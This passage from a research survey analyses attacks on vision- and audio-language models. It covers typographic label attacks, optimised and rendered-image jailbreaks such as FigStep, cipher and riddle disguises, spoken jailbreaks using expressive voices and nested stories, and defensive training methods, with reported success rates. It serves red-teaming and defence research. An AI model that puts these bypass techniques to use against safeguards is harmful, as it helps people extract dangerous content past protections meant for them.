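Vision-language models often do not follow the written words in an image. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never followed the on-screen text on object questions, but it did on 41% of multiple-choice questions. The objects may have been easier to recognise, or the text may have had more influence when it matched a listed option. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested 47 models on images where a word contradicted an object, and 35 did clearly better when asked about the word than about the object. When a word contradicted its own ink colour, most models identified the word and the colour about equally well.

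That second result seems to conflict with Teker and colleagues' finding that most of the six answer-generating models they tested named the word instead of the ink color. But their question was deliberately ambiguous and could reasonably refer to the word. With other phrasings, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy in naming the ink color ranged from 24% to 97%. It was 31% with an instruction to ignore the word and 60% with a shorter question that did not mention the word. Westerhoff and colleagues also found that a warning about typographic attacks made little difference.

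In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied eleven models that had to choose between an image and their own expectations about it. Degrading the object that contradicted the expectation could change a model's choice, but degrading an equal area elsewhere in the image did not. If written words compete with objects in the same way, adding a label could work better when the attacker also partly hides the object.

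The largest test on recent models measures how well they can identify where a photograph was taken. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited the signs in 5,111 scenes, either removing the text or replacing it with text that pointed to another place, and showed the images to 20 models from seven providers. The median error rose from 282 km with the original signs to 1,347 km with false ones. But only 6.5–20.1% of guesses, depending on the model, were within 50 km of the false location, so the signs were much better at causing errors than at steering models to a chosen place.

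Much of the drop in the models' scores came from losing the true text. The models averaged 47.1 with the original signs, 37.7 with the text removed and 29.9 with false text, on a scale where a perfect guess scores 100 and a guess 138 km off scores 50. Removing the text therefore accounts for 9.4 of the 17.2 points lost with false text.

The version without text also measures how much a model relies on written words while leaving the rest of the image in place, which the other typographic tests do not do. Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on signs more than the average model did but was harder to mislead with them. Removing the text lowered its score by 13.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and false text lowered it by only another 5.8, compared with an average of 7.8.

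## Images that bypass the refusals of vision-language models

A jailbreak image gets a model past a refusal, whereas a false label in a picture makes the model misread what it sees. Attackers can make jailbreak images in two ways. They can make an optimised image by using a model's gradients to tune the pixels until the model stops refusing, and the result may look like noise. They can also make a rendered request by putting the harmful content into a readable picture, such as written words or a scene, and keeping the typed text harmless.

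Optimised images can bypass refusals because pixel values, unlike words, are almost continuous, and because an image has far more possible values than a short text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) compares a 20-token text attack with an image of 512 by 512 pixels. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, the text has about $10^{104}$ possible values and the image about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. Requests rendered as images need no gradients, but they depend on safeguards covering pictures less well than typed text.

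In 2023, Qi and colleagues optimised a single image that led a model to comply with many different harmful requests. Carlini and colleagues also used optimised images that year to draw harmful text from models whose weights they could read. Gong and colleagues introduced FigStep, which presents a harmful request as a picture of text, in the same year. According to *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025), FigStep succeeded in 36% of attempts on GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input, and a modified version succeeded in 70%.

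### Optimised images rarely work on other models

An outsider attacking a closed model has to optimise an image on an open one and hope that it transfers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on more than 40 open vision-language models. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, about equally fast whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. This suggests that weak safeguard coverage does not explain why optimised images succeed against a model with readable weights. The evidence is not conclusive, because building a vision-language model can undo some of the language model's safety training.

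The images had little or no effect on other models, even when the researchers optimised one image against eight models at once, or when the new model shared an image encoder or a language model with the attacked one. They found partial transfer only between models that started from the same weights and had overlapping training data. In those cases, the image raised a harmfulness score, assigned by Claude 3 Opus, from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Optimising against eight models closely related to the target usually gave strong transfer, but an outsider attacking a commercial product is unlikely to have eight such models.

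Text jailbreaks transferred much better between models from the same collection. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimised each jailbreak against two models and tried it on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model. The easier channel to attack may therefore depend on whether the attacker has the model's weights. Images may offer more freedom to an attacker who has them, while text may transfer better to models whose weights are hidden.

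Gupta and colleagues explain the difference with a pair of simple models. The first computes $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input $x$. The second gives identical outputs but has rotated internal vectors, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and correspondingly rotated weights, $Q^{T}w$. Any change to $x$ affects both models equally. But if an attacker adds $\delta$ to the internal vector, the first output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$. For the most damaging $\delta$ of a given size and a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the share of the effect that carries over has an average size of about

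$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With $H = 4096$, this is 1.2%, and half the time the effect has the wrong sign.

They argue that an image is like $\delta$ to the language model. It arrives as vectors from a projector, a small network that converts the image encoder's output into the language model's format, and each vision-language model has learned its own conversion. They found that no two of the models they compared had similar image vectors after the projector. Attacks did transfer when they optimised those vectors directly. However, pixels are input data, like words, so an attack on them would transfer perfectly in the simple example. The argument works only if real models respond differently to unusual pixels, and the proof does not show why they would. The experiments also covered only models with a separate image encoder and projector.

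Later work found an image that does transfer to other models. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised an image on one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and tried it on five others. Average attack success rose from 41% to 71% on one set of harmful requests and from 6% to 52% on another.

The attack also rewords the typed request, which accounts for some of its success. Cui and colleagues tested the new wording without the image on four of the five models. It made no difference on average for the first set, but it raised the success rate for the second from 6% to about 25%. Adding the image brought the rate to 72% for the first set and 58% for the second, so the image accounted for most of the increase.

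The evidence for closed models is weaker. The average success rate across GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku rose from 20% to 32%. These are small, older models, and the percentages appear to come from only about 50 requests per model. Cui and colleagues also report no test of the wording alone, so the text may explain part of the rise.

### The same request as text and as a picture

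A rendered request succeeds only if the model understands it and then fails to refuse. For channel $m$, let $u_m$ be the share of requests that the model understands well enough to carry out, and $r_m$ the share of those that it refuses. The attack success rate is then

$$P_m = u_m\,(1 - r_m)$$

Suppose a model correctly interprets every typed request and refuses 95% of them, so typed attacks succeed 5% of the time. If it correctly interprets 80% of the same requests when they are shown as pictures, and refuses 60% of those, picture attacks succeed 32% of the time. If it correctly interprets only 10% of the pictures, and still refuses 60% of those, the success rate falls to 4%, even though the safeguard is just as weak. A low success rate for picture attacks can therefore result from strong safeguards or from the model's failure to interpret the pictures.

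In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented 472 harmful intents to ten open models in several forms, and GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal. The table below shows refusal rates in percent. In the two picture columns, the typed text was a neutral question about the activity in the image.

| Model | Typed request | Picture of harmful words | Picture of a harmful scene |
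|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 89.2 | 57.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.1 | 55.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 |
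| Average | 92.6 | 87.5 | 65.3 |

All ten models refused harmful scenes less often than typed requests, and eight of them also refused pictures of words less often. The large gap for scenes is hard to interpret because, as Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, a picture can show a bomb but can hardly show fraud or a breach of privacy. A model that answers a neutral question about a scene may not have recognised the harmful intent. Pictures of words leave less room for misunderstanding, but their average gap is only 5 points. Part of that gap may also come from the choice of requests, because Li and colleagues selected intents that models consistently refused as text.

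*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest closed models in these comparisons, all since superseded. Its attacks disguise the harmful part of a request so that the model has to work it out, and most have both a text and an image version. One uses a cipher, another replaces the harmful thing with a harmless stand-in, and a third uses riddles. The replacement attack has two image versions: one swaps an object in a scene, and the other swaps a word on something like a book cover. Three language models judged the responses to requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful tasks. The table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one of several attempts produced full compliance.

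| Model | Cipher, text | Cipher, image | Replacement, text | Replacement, object in image | Replacement, word in image | Riddle, text | Riddle, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 40.9 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 12.9 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 97.5 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 67.9 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 16.9 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 24.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 86.2 | 29.5 | 35.6 | 51.5 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
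| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 | 87.4 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 58.1 | 62.3 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 45.6 | 48.6 | – | 6.3 |

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to images. The cipher results for Claude Haiku 4.5 support this, since the two versions differ only in how the request is delivered. Overall, though, the image version was more successful in only 11 of 23 comparisons. The text riddles succeeded more often on all five models that have results for both versions, which Azulay and colleagues attribute to the visual riddles being more ambiguous. In terms of the formula, the pictures lowered $u_m$, so the riddle results are weak evidence about refusals. If models' poor reading of images limits these attacks, the attacks could become more effective as that reading improves.

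They also retested FigStep, which succeeded on 45.9% of requests with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49.1% with Qwen3-VL-235B, but on no more than 11.3% with the other four models. All six can read text in pictures, so the difference probably comes from how well each developer's safeguards cover such text.

Coverage can also vary by topic within one channel. Kumar and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI tested Llama 4, GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Typed requests rarely succeeded. With Llama 4 models, FigStep succeeded on 9.1% of general harmful requests but on 75% of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Safety training that covers some topics better than others could explain the difference, but a general preference for text or images would not, because both sets of requests entered through the same channel.

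Two other studies disagree about which channel is weaker. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) tests an attack on open models with requests shown as pictures of text and with the same requests typed out, and infers that safeguards are stronger for typed text. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) estimates that attacks succeeded 22.2% of the time with harmful text beside a harmless image, 15.7% with text embedded in an image, and 16.6% with a harmful image and harmless text. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so these estimates don't establish a ranking, but they don't suggest that images were the easier route.

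### A blank image can change refusals

Even a blank image can change whether a model refuses a request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky. Using both kinds let them distinguish a model that refuses more of everything from one that has become better at recognising harm. They tested 17 open models in 22 settings, counting reasoning mode on and off as separate settings.

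Let $H$ and $F$ be the shares of harmful and harmless requests that a model refuses, and let $z$ convert a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The refusal threshold is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

and a lower value means that the model refuses more. The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and looser in 7. One version of LLaVA-1.5 went from refusing 61.8% of harmful requests to refusing 29.3%. Qwen3-VL-2B became stricter, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as a blank image in most settings.

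Li and colleagues concluded from their ten models that refusal depends primarily on the text, and Zhang and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect. Their findings conflict less than this suggests. LLaVA's drop from 61.8% to 29.3% lowers $z(H)$ by 0.85. The same change in $z(H)$ would lower a 99% refusal rate on harmful requests to 93%. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested refused over 90% of the typed requests, so a shift of this size would have been hard to see. Even if the presence of an image affects refusal, the wording of the request can still matter more.

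The image seems to affect refusals without changing how the model reads the request. In most of the settings, the image came after the text, and because these models process their input from left to right, it could not alter their internal representation of the request, yet refusal rates still changed. In MiMo-VL-7B, for example, the blank image lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 93.9% to 67.9%. When the researchers stopped later parts of the input and the answer from attending to the image, the rate rose to 96.0%.

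Wei and colleagues offer a similar explanation for harmful requests with images, based on three older open models. They argue that the models recognise the harm but fail to refuse because the image moves their internal state away from the region associated with refusals. Simple classifiers could use the models' internal vectors to tell jailbroken requests from both refused and benign ones, and many of the harmful answers included safety warnings. The warnings are more direct evidence that the models recognised the harm, because a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

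A blank image is therefore not a neutral substitute when testing refusals, just as silence was not a neutral substitute for sound. Measuring an image's effect also requires a test with no image.

### Text dominance and refusals

The experiment by Li and colleagues also shows that text dominated the models' decisions to refuse. With no image, replacing a harmful question with a harmless one cut the average refusal rate from 92.6% to 2.6%. Adding a harmful picture to the harmless question raised the rate only to 18.0%, and adding one to the harmful question lowered it from 92.6% to 90.9%. The models thus refused less often when the harmful content came through the image than when it came through the text.

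On this measure of reliance, the concentration claim fails for jailbreaks of these models, as long as the models understood a large enough share of the requests they failed to refuse. It fails because a jailbreak has to avoid triggering a refusal, whereas an attack meant to produce a wrong label has to influence the decision. The more a refusal depends on typed words, the more an attacker gains by putting the harmful content somewhere else.

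The verdict could change if we measured which channel decides a model's ordinary answers. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4o usually followed everyday photographs over false text. Kumar and colleagues found GPT-4o easier to jailbreak through images than through typed text, although less so than Llama 4. The preferred channel and the more attackable one may therefore be the same for GPT-4o, as the concentration claim predicts. But weak safeguard coverage of images would also explain the results for GPT-4o and the ten open models. None of these studies measured both ordinary reliance and jailbreak success on the same models, so they can't show how often the preferred channel is also the easier one to attack.

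A defender of the concentration claim could reply that an image acts only after the model has turned it into language-like representations, so the attack goes through language, the dominant channel. Some evidence supports this. Li and colleagues found 48–130 neurons per model that help produce refusals of harmful text. Disabling them lowered refusals of harmful scenes by 20 points on average, so refusing pictures partly depends on the same neurons. Cui and colleagues also found text-like patterns in the transferable images they made, and suggest that many models have learned to recognise these patterns.

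If models converted pictures fully into language before deciding whether to refuse, the safeguards for text should work equally well on pictures. In tests by Li and colleagues, this was closest to true for pictures of words, which the models refused nearly as often as typed requests. The images most like language were therefore the least useful to an attacker. Blank images are even harder to reconcile with that explanation, because they contain no language to convert. Zhang and colleagues compared blank images with filler text of the same length. In 11 of the 15 comparisons where the blank image had a clear effect, the text had a much weaker effect or the opposite one.

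## Attacks through audio

Speech, like writing in a picture, can give a model language without using the text input. It also carries a voice, a tone and any background sound. Several studies have measured whether audio-language models follow speech or typed text when the two conflict. Others have tried to jailbreak some of the same models through both speech and text.

### How often text wins against speech

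Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, gave four models a recorded sentence and a transcript with one detail changed, such as a number or a time of day. The models were asked about that detail and given two answers to choose from, one matching the recording and the other the transcript. They were told that the transcript might be wrong and that they should answer from what they heard. The text dominance ratio (TDR) is the share of answers that followed the transcript, and is similar to Deng and colleagues' text preference ratio for images. The table gives results in percent for 57,602 items in eight languages.

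| Model | Correct from audio alone | Correct from transcript alone | TDR, all languages | TDR, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2 | 98.2 | 16.6 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 98.1 | 23.2 | 11.3 |
| Ultravox v0.6 | 82.2 | 83.1 | 48.8 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 69.2 |

A ratio below 50% means that the model followed the recording more often than the text. Only Qwen2-Audio followed the text most of the time. Billa told the models to trust the recording, which probably lowered all the ratios, and did not test them with an instruction to trust the text. The figures therefore don't establish whether audio or text dominates in Gemini and GPT-4o.

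The ratio also includes ordinary mistakes. Because each question has only two possible answers, a model that mishears the detail picks the transcript's answer even if it has never seen the transcript. Qwen2-Audio got 22.1% of the questions wrong from audio alone, so the text accounts for about 41 of its 63 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the text accounts for about 16 of 23.

An earlier study, *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025), found a much larger effect. Adding a false description lowered Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on questions about sounds from 87.5% to 1.5%. But the study's prompt presented the description as derived from the audio, so relying on the text was reasonable.

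### Weighing evidence or hearing it

Billa argues that the models recognize speech well enough but fail at "arbitration", meaning that they weigh speech against text less well than they weigh one text against another. The best evidence comes from replacing the recording with an automatic transcript while keeping the same warnings. When the two texts conflicted, Gemini followed the wrong one only 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o only 0.9%. This comparison is slightly unfair, because Billa kept only the items where the transcription software got the key detail right, while the audio test included items where the models misrecognized the speech. Even after subtracting the 7.3% of questions that GPT-4o got wrong when given only the audio, its rate is about 16% with audio, compared with 0.9% with the transcript.

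Billa's other evidence is weaker. Telling Gemini that someone had deliberately corrupted the transcript cut its ratio from 19.0% to 3.8% on the English and Japanese items. Because each item has only two answers, a model can lower its ratio by rejecting whichever answer the transcript supports, without using the recording.

The fine-tuning experiment has a similar problem. Training Ultravox's language model on conflicting examples lowered its ratio from 49.4% to 25.5%, while training only the layer that passes audio to the language model raised it to 75.9%. Billa concludes that the language model causes the preference. But both kinds of training reduced audio-only accuracy to about 55%, close to guessing. The first version may have learned to choose the answer the transcript contradicted, and the second may have followed the text because it could no longer use the audio.

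Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, looked for the cause inside Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, using items adapted from Billa's. They identified the attention heads and neurons that mattered most for answering from text, then replaced their activity at the text's positions with average values. This raised the share of Qwen2-Audio's answers that followed the recording from 33% to 82% on items with a changed adjective, and Ultravox's share from 18% to 95% on items with a changed number.

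These results show that the model retains information from the recording even when its output follows the text, which supports Billa's view. Cho and colleagues go further and conclude that the text pathway suppresses the audio. Their experiment can't distinguish suppression from the text outweighing the audio. In an additive classifier, deleting the text's contribution would also make the output follow the audio, even though the text had never interfered with the audio signal.

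They also found that the order of the inputs affected which one Qwen2-Audio followed. It followed the text in 70–71% of cases when the text came last, but in only 47–50% when the recording came last. Ultravox followed the text in 56–66% of cases in either order.

Models also rely more on the words in a recording than on the voice. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark called LISTEN, on which many models behaved as "transcribers" and did little better than guessing when the words gave no clue to the speaker's emotion. A researcher who treats audio as one channel may therefore miss this large difference in reliance.

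### The same request typed and spoken

In a conflict test, the model receives a recording and text that contradict each other. A spoken jailbreak usually involves no such conflict, because the attacker can put the whole request into the recording. A model could therefore favour text in every conflict test and still obey speech when there is no competing text.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, gave leading open and closed models the same harmful requests in typed and spoken form, and the models refused both about equally often. The safeguards worked much less well when only the sound revealed a risk, for example when a child's voice asked how to change a ceiling light bulb. The strongest models could usually identify the speaker as a child if asked, and they responded appropriately when the text mentioned it, but they often failed to act on the voice alone. This is a gap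 in safeguard coverage rather than a jailbreak, and it is in the part of the recording that the models rely on least.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, offer a reason why typed and spoken requests might succeed about equally often. Many audio models learn to turn speech into internal representations like those of the same words in text. Let $\delta$ be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the representations of spoken and typed jailbreaks. The chances of an unsafe answer then satisfy

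$$\big|P_{\text{audio}}(\text{unsafe}) - P_{\text{text}}(\text{unsafe})\big| \le \sqrt{\delta/2}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.02, the two success rates can differ by at most 10 points, so a jailbreak that works 80% of the time as text must work at least 70% of the time as speech. If $\delta$ is 2 or more, the bound places no limit on the difference. In a system that transcribes speech perfectly before passing the text to a language model, $\delta$ is zero and the two rates are equal.

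Chen and colleagues call this a curse because better understanding of speech brings the weaknesses of text with it. In their tests on recent omni-modal models, text jailbreaks converted to speech worked about as well as attacks designed for audio, and often better. The bound also limits how much easier speech can be to attack than text. For a model with a very small $\delta$, measuring reliance could not help a defender choose between speech and text.

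### Changes of voice and style

In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used speech software to read text jailbreaks aloud in a neutral voice and in five expressive styles. Each jailbreak wraps a harmful request in a nested story, and the attacker needs only black-box access. The table gives success rates in percent on three collections of harmful requests.

| Model | Requests | Typed | Neutral voice | Best of five styles |
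|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | AdvBench | 44.4 | 48.1 | 57.9 |
| | JailbreakBench | 40.0 | 47.3 | 66.7 |
| | MaliciousInstruct | 43.0 | 49.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | AdvBench | 86.2 | 84.0 | 88.7 |
| | JailbreakBench | 84.0 | 88.0 | 88.3 |
| | MaliciousInstruct | 73.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AdvBench | 98.9 | 56.2 | 84.6 |
| | JailbreakBench | 76.7 | 62.3 | 70.3 |
| | MaliciousInstruct | 93.0 | 66.0 | 86.0 |

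The figure for GPT-4o Realtime rose from 44.4% with one typed version to 57.9% with the best of five spoken ones. Choosing the best style explains little of this increase, since the five styles averaged 55.7% on AdvBench. A neutral voice reached only 48.1%, so most of the increase came from the expressive delivery.

Delivery had much less effect without the story. When Yu and colleagues had the software read plain harmful requests, an urgent tone raised the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini. Out of 300 requests, that is about two more successes on GPT-4o Realtime and four more on Gemini.

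Spoken attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni succeeded less often than text attacks on all three collections. Only 13.1% of the failed spoken attempts were refusals, and in the rest the model stopped too early or repeated itself, so the lower success rate doesn't show that its safeguards cover speech better. In the earlier formula $P_m = u_m(1-r_m)$, speech mainly lowered $u_m$, the share of requests that the model could carry out. The size of the drop in success is uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives 80.3% for the neutral voice on AdvBench instead of 56.2%.

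*StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared typed and spoken requests, without a nested story, on four open models. It also tested requests reworded to sound emotional. The full attack then varied the emotion, age and gender of the voice. A small network chose a combination for each request, and the attack allowed up to three attempts. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | Original, typed | Original, spoken | Emotional wording, typed | Emotional wording, spoken | Full attack, spoken |
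|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.1 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 22.2 |
| MERaLiON | 1.5 | 4.0 | 12.1 | 20.5 | 37.8 |
| Ultravox v0.4.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 9.6 | 5.4 | 16.9 |

With the same wording, spoken requests succeeded more often than typed ones in six of eight comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. The differences for the original requests may come from very few cases. The success rates for spoken requests are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with one attempt at each of the 50 test requests. In that case, Qwen2-Audio's 10.0% would be just five successes. The rates for typed requests are not multiples of 2%, so they may come from a different set of trials.

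The voice probably contributed to the full attack's success, beyond any benefit from having several attempts. Li and colleagues found that changing the style raised the success rate, while repeating the original recordings did not.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared types of attack on ten open models under the same conditions. Plain spoken requests succeeded 7.1% of the time, and putting the request in a fictional setting raised this to 37.6%. The most successful attack, at 45.8%, used up to 20 recordings of each request in different voices, accents or languages, and was counted as a success if any of them worked. If the attempts were independent, a 3% chance of success on each of 20 would produce about that rate. Twenty versions with altered sound, such as added noise or a different pitch, reached 22.3%.

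The 20 voice variations also took longer, at about 75 seconds per request compared with 12 for the fictional setting. An attacker with little time would therefore do better to change the words than the voice. Feng and colleagues gave the models only audio, so their results can be used to compare audio attacks with each other but not to tell whether text would have been easier.

### Optimised sound

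An attacker with white-box access can also optimise the waveform, much as others optimise pixels. WhisperInject, a method by Dingeto and colleagues that Feng and colleagues cite, hides model-generated harmful content inside harmless-sounding audio. Most such work aims at jailbreaks, but Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tried in *SOUNDBREAK* to make models that take video, sound and text give wrong answers by altering only the sound.

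The attack adds a single optimised ten-second noise pattern to every clip, repeating it for longer ones. The six objectives tested for optimising the noise included pushing the audio encoder's output away from its normal value and drawing the model's attention toward the sound. On AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos with sound, the encoder objective alone changed 89.1% of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers. Using all six together changed 96.0%, which cut accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%.

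In the strongest attack, the added sound had roughly four times the power of the original soundtrack. The sound optimized to draw the model's attention had slightly less power than the soundtrack and changed 56.2% of the answers. Loud noise might cause errors just by drowning out information needed to answer the questions, and Hussain and colleagues report no comparison with silence or random noise. However, the model's 3.9% accuracy under the strongest attack is worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test, so that attack must have done more than remove the original sound. The video and question were intact, but the model still gave wrong answers with nearly as much confidence as it had before the attack.

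The attack was much less effective on other datasets. The same noise changed 59.5% of correct answers on a set of dialogues about household videos but only 13.8% on questions about musical performances. Noise optimised on the musical clips changed 89.1% of the answers about those clips and 2.3% on AVQA.

Attacks also seemed to transfer poorly between models, but the researchers tested this with the objective that had worked worst on AVQA. That objective changed only 10.3% of answers on VideoLLaMA2 itself, and its success rates were 4.6% and 3.6% when they moved the attack from VideoLLaMA2 to two Qwen omni-modal models. For the much stronger encoder objective, they measured how far the noise moved the other models' encodings, but not how many answers it changed. The noise moved those encodings less than VideoLLaMA2's own, so its effect would probably be weaker, but we don't know by how much.

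Different models and different kinds of question may explain why the 96% seems to clash with the Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark, where replacing only the sound lowered accuracy by at most 1% on average. Because of these differences, the two results together are not strong evidence that an attacker can control a model through a channel it normally ignores. The benchmark's questions could be answered from any one channel, while many AVQA questions require both sound and video. VideoLLaMA2 may have relied heavily on the sound in the clips where the attack worked best.

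SoundBreak therefore doesn't settle the concentration claim. It shows that audio can be highly vulnerable to attack in a model with two other inputs, but Hussain and colleagues neither measured how much VideoLLaMA2 relied on the sound nor attacked the video for comparison. Running the same clips with silent soundtracks would measure the model's reliance on sound, and optimising a change to the video would provide the comparison.

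### Models with both reliance and attack results

The clearest evidence against the concentration claim comes from Qwen2-Audio, because Billa tested the same 7-billion-parameter version as Li and colleagues. The model followed typed text in 69% of English conflicts despite instructions to do the opposite, yet spoken harmful requests succeeded more often than typed ones. Safeguard coverage could explain this. Li and colleagues plotted the internal representations of harmful and harmless requests for three of the models they tested, including Qwen2-Audio, and the two groups overlapped more in speech than in text. A model that detects harm less reliably in speech could be easier to jailbreak through speech, even if it usually follows text when the two conflict.

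This counterexample is uncertain because Qwen2-Audio's preference for text disappeared when the recording came last, and the difference in attack success may come from only a few requests. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) also found a small difference in the other direction. A model it calls Qwen2 gave more toxic responses to typed prompts than to spoken ones, while Phi-4 showed the reverse pattern.

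Qwen2.5-Omni's results with the nested stories would fit the claim if text dominates over speech in that model, but none of these studies measured whether it does. The model's more vulnerable channel also depends on the attack, since emotionally worded requests succeeded slightly more often as speech. The Ultravox results don't settle the question either, because Billa used a different version from Li and colleagues, and the more vulnerable channel changed with the wording.

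GPT-4o usually followed the recording when told to, and GPT-4o Realtime was somewhat easier to jailbreak through speech. The jailbreak result is what the claim predicts if audio dominates, but Billa's test did not establish that it does, and the two studies may have used different versions of the model. Dominance is also unmeasured for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where speech in a neutral voice succeeded more often than text on two collections of requests and less often on the third.

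## What happens when one channel is defended

To test the redundancy claim, a researcher has to protect one channel, let the attacker switch to another, and measure how much a second defence adds. Most defence studies do only part of this. Some protect every channel at once, which hides what each defence contributes, and others protect one channel and attack only that one.

### Training that balances the channels

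Yang and colleagues designed Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT) to increase the guaranteed radius in their own bound. In an ordinary fusion classifier, the weights of the final layer determine both how well a channel separates two labels and how much that channel counts in the decision. CRMT uses different numbers for the two jobs. The score for label $k$ becomes

$$h_k(x) = a_k^{(1)}\,\tilde W_k^{(1)}\phi^{(1)}(x^{(1)}) + a_k^{(2)}\,\tilde W_k^{(2)}\phi^{(2)}(x^{(2)}) + b_k$$

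Within each channel, the vectors $\tilde W_k$ have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. The separate weights $a_k$ control how much the channel counts for each label. Training then has two steps:

1. The whole model learns to classify, with an added penalty that is largest when the correct label barely beats a rival on one channel alone. This makes the model keep learning from a channel it would otherwise neglect.
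2. The encoders and the vectors $\tilde W_k$ stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights $a_k$ to increase the guaranteed radius.

On Kinetics-Sounds, a model with ordinary training was 50.6 points less accurate when audio was attacked than when vision was attacked. CRMT reduced this gap to 35.5 points. Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked examples, reduced it more, to 26.3 points alone and 23.4 points combined with CRMT.

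The benefit also varied between datasets. When Yang and colleagues attacked both channels together, CRMT raised accuracy from 26.8% to 46.8% on Kinetics-Sounds, but only from 43.1% to 43.3% on UCF101, where the channels are colour frames and the motion between them. On the VGGSound transformer, they could apply only CRMT's first step, and accuracy under attacks on audio rose by less than a percentage point.

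None of these models protects audio alone, so they don't test the redundancy claim directly. The ordinary model's results weakly support it. Attacks on vision lowered that model's accuracy by only 2.7 points, so if audio had been perfectly defended, defending vision as well could have recovered at most 2.7 points against this attack.

VARMAT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, also trains all channels together. It adds a penalty to fast adversarial training, which uses examples from a cheap single-step attack:

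$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \beta \sum_{m} \big\|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}\big\|$$

The gradient norm measures how steeply the model's error rises as the features of channel $m$ change. The channel with the largest norm adds most to the sum, so training reduces that norm the most. The penalty leaves out the size of the features because a model could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking them.

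The abstract reports robustness improvements of 12.73%, 22.21% and 11.19% on three datasets. These are percentage points, and each is the largest gain on its dataset across several training methods and attacks. On CMU-MOSEI, the share of clips that a model classified correctly both before and after an attack rose from 55.76% to 68.49%, but the smallest gain on that dataset was 0.36 points. On AVMNIST, which pairs images with audio, the share rose by 11.19 points, from 1.55% to 12.74%, so the model still failed on most examples. Its accuracy without an attack also fell, from 67.7% to 62.2%.

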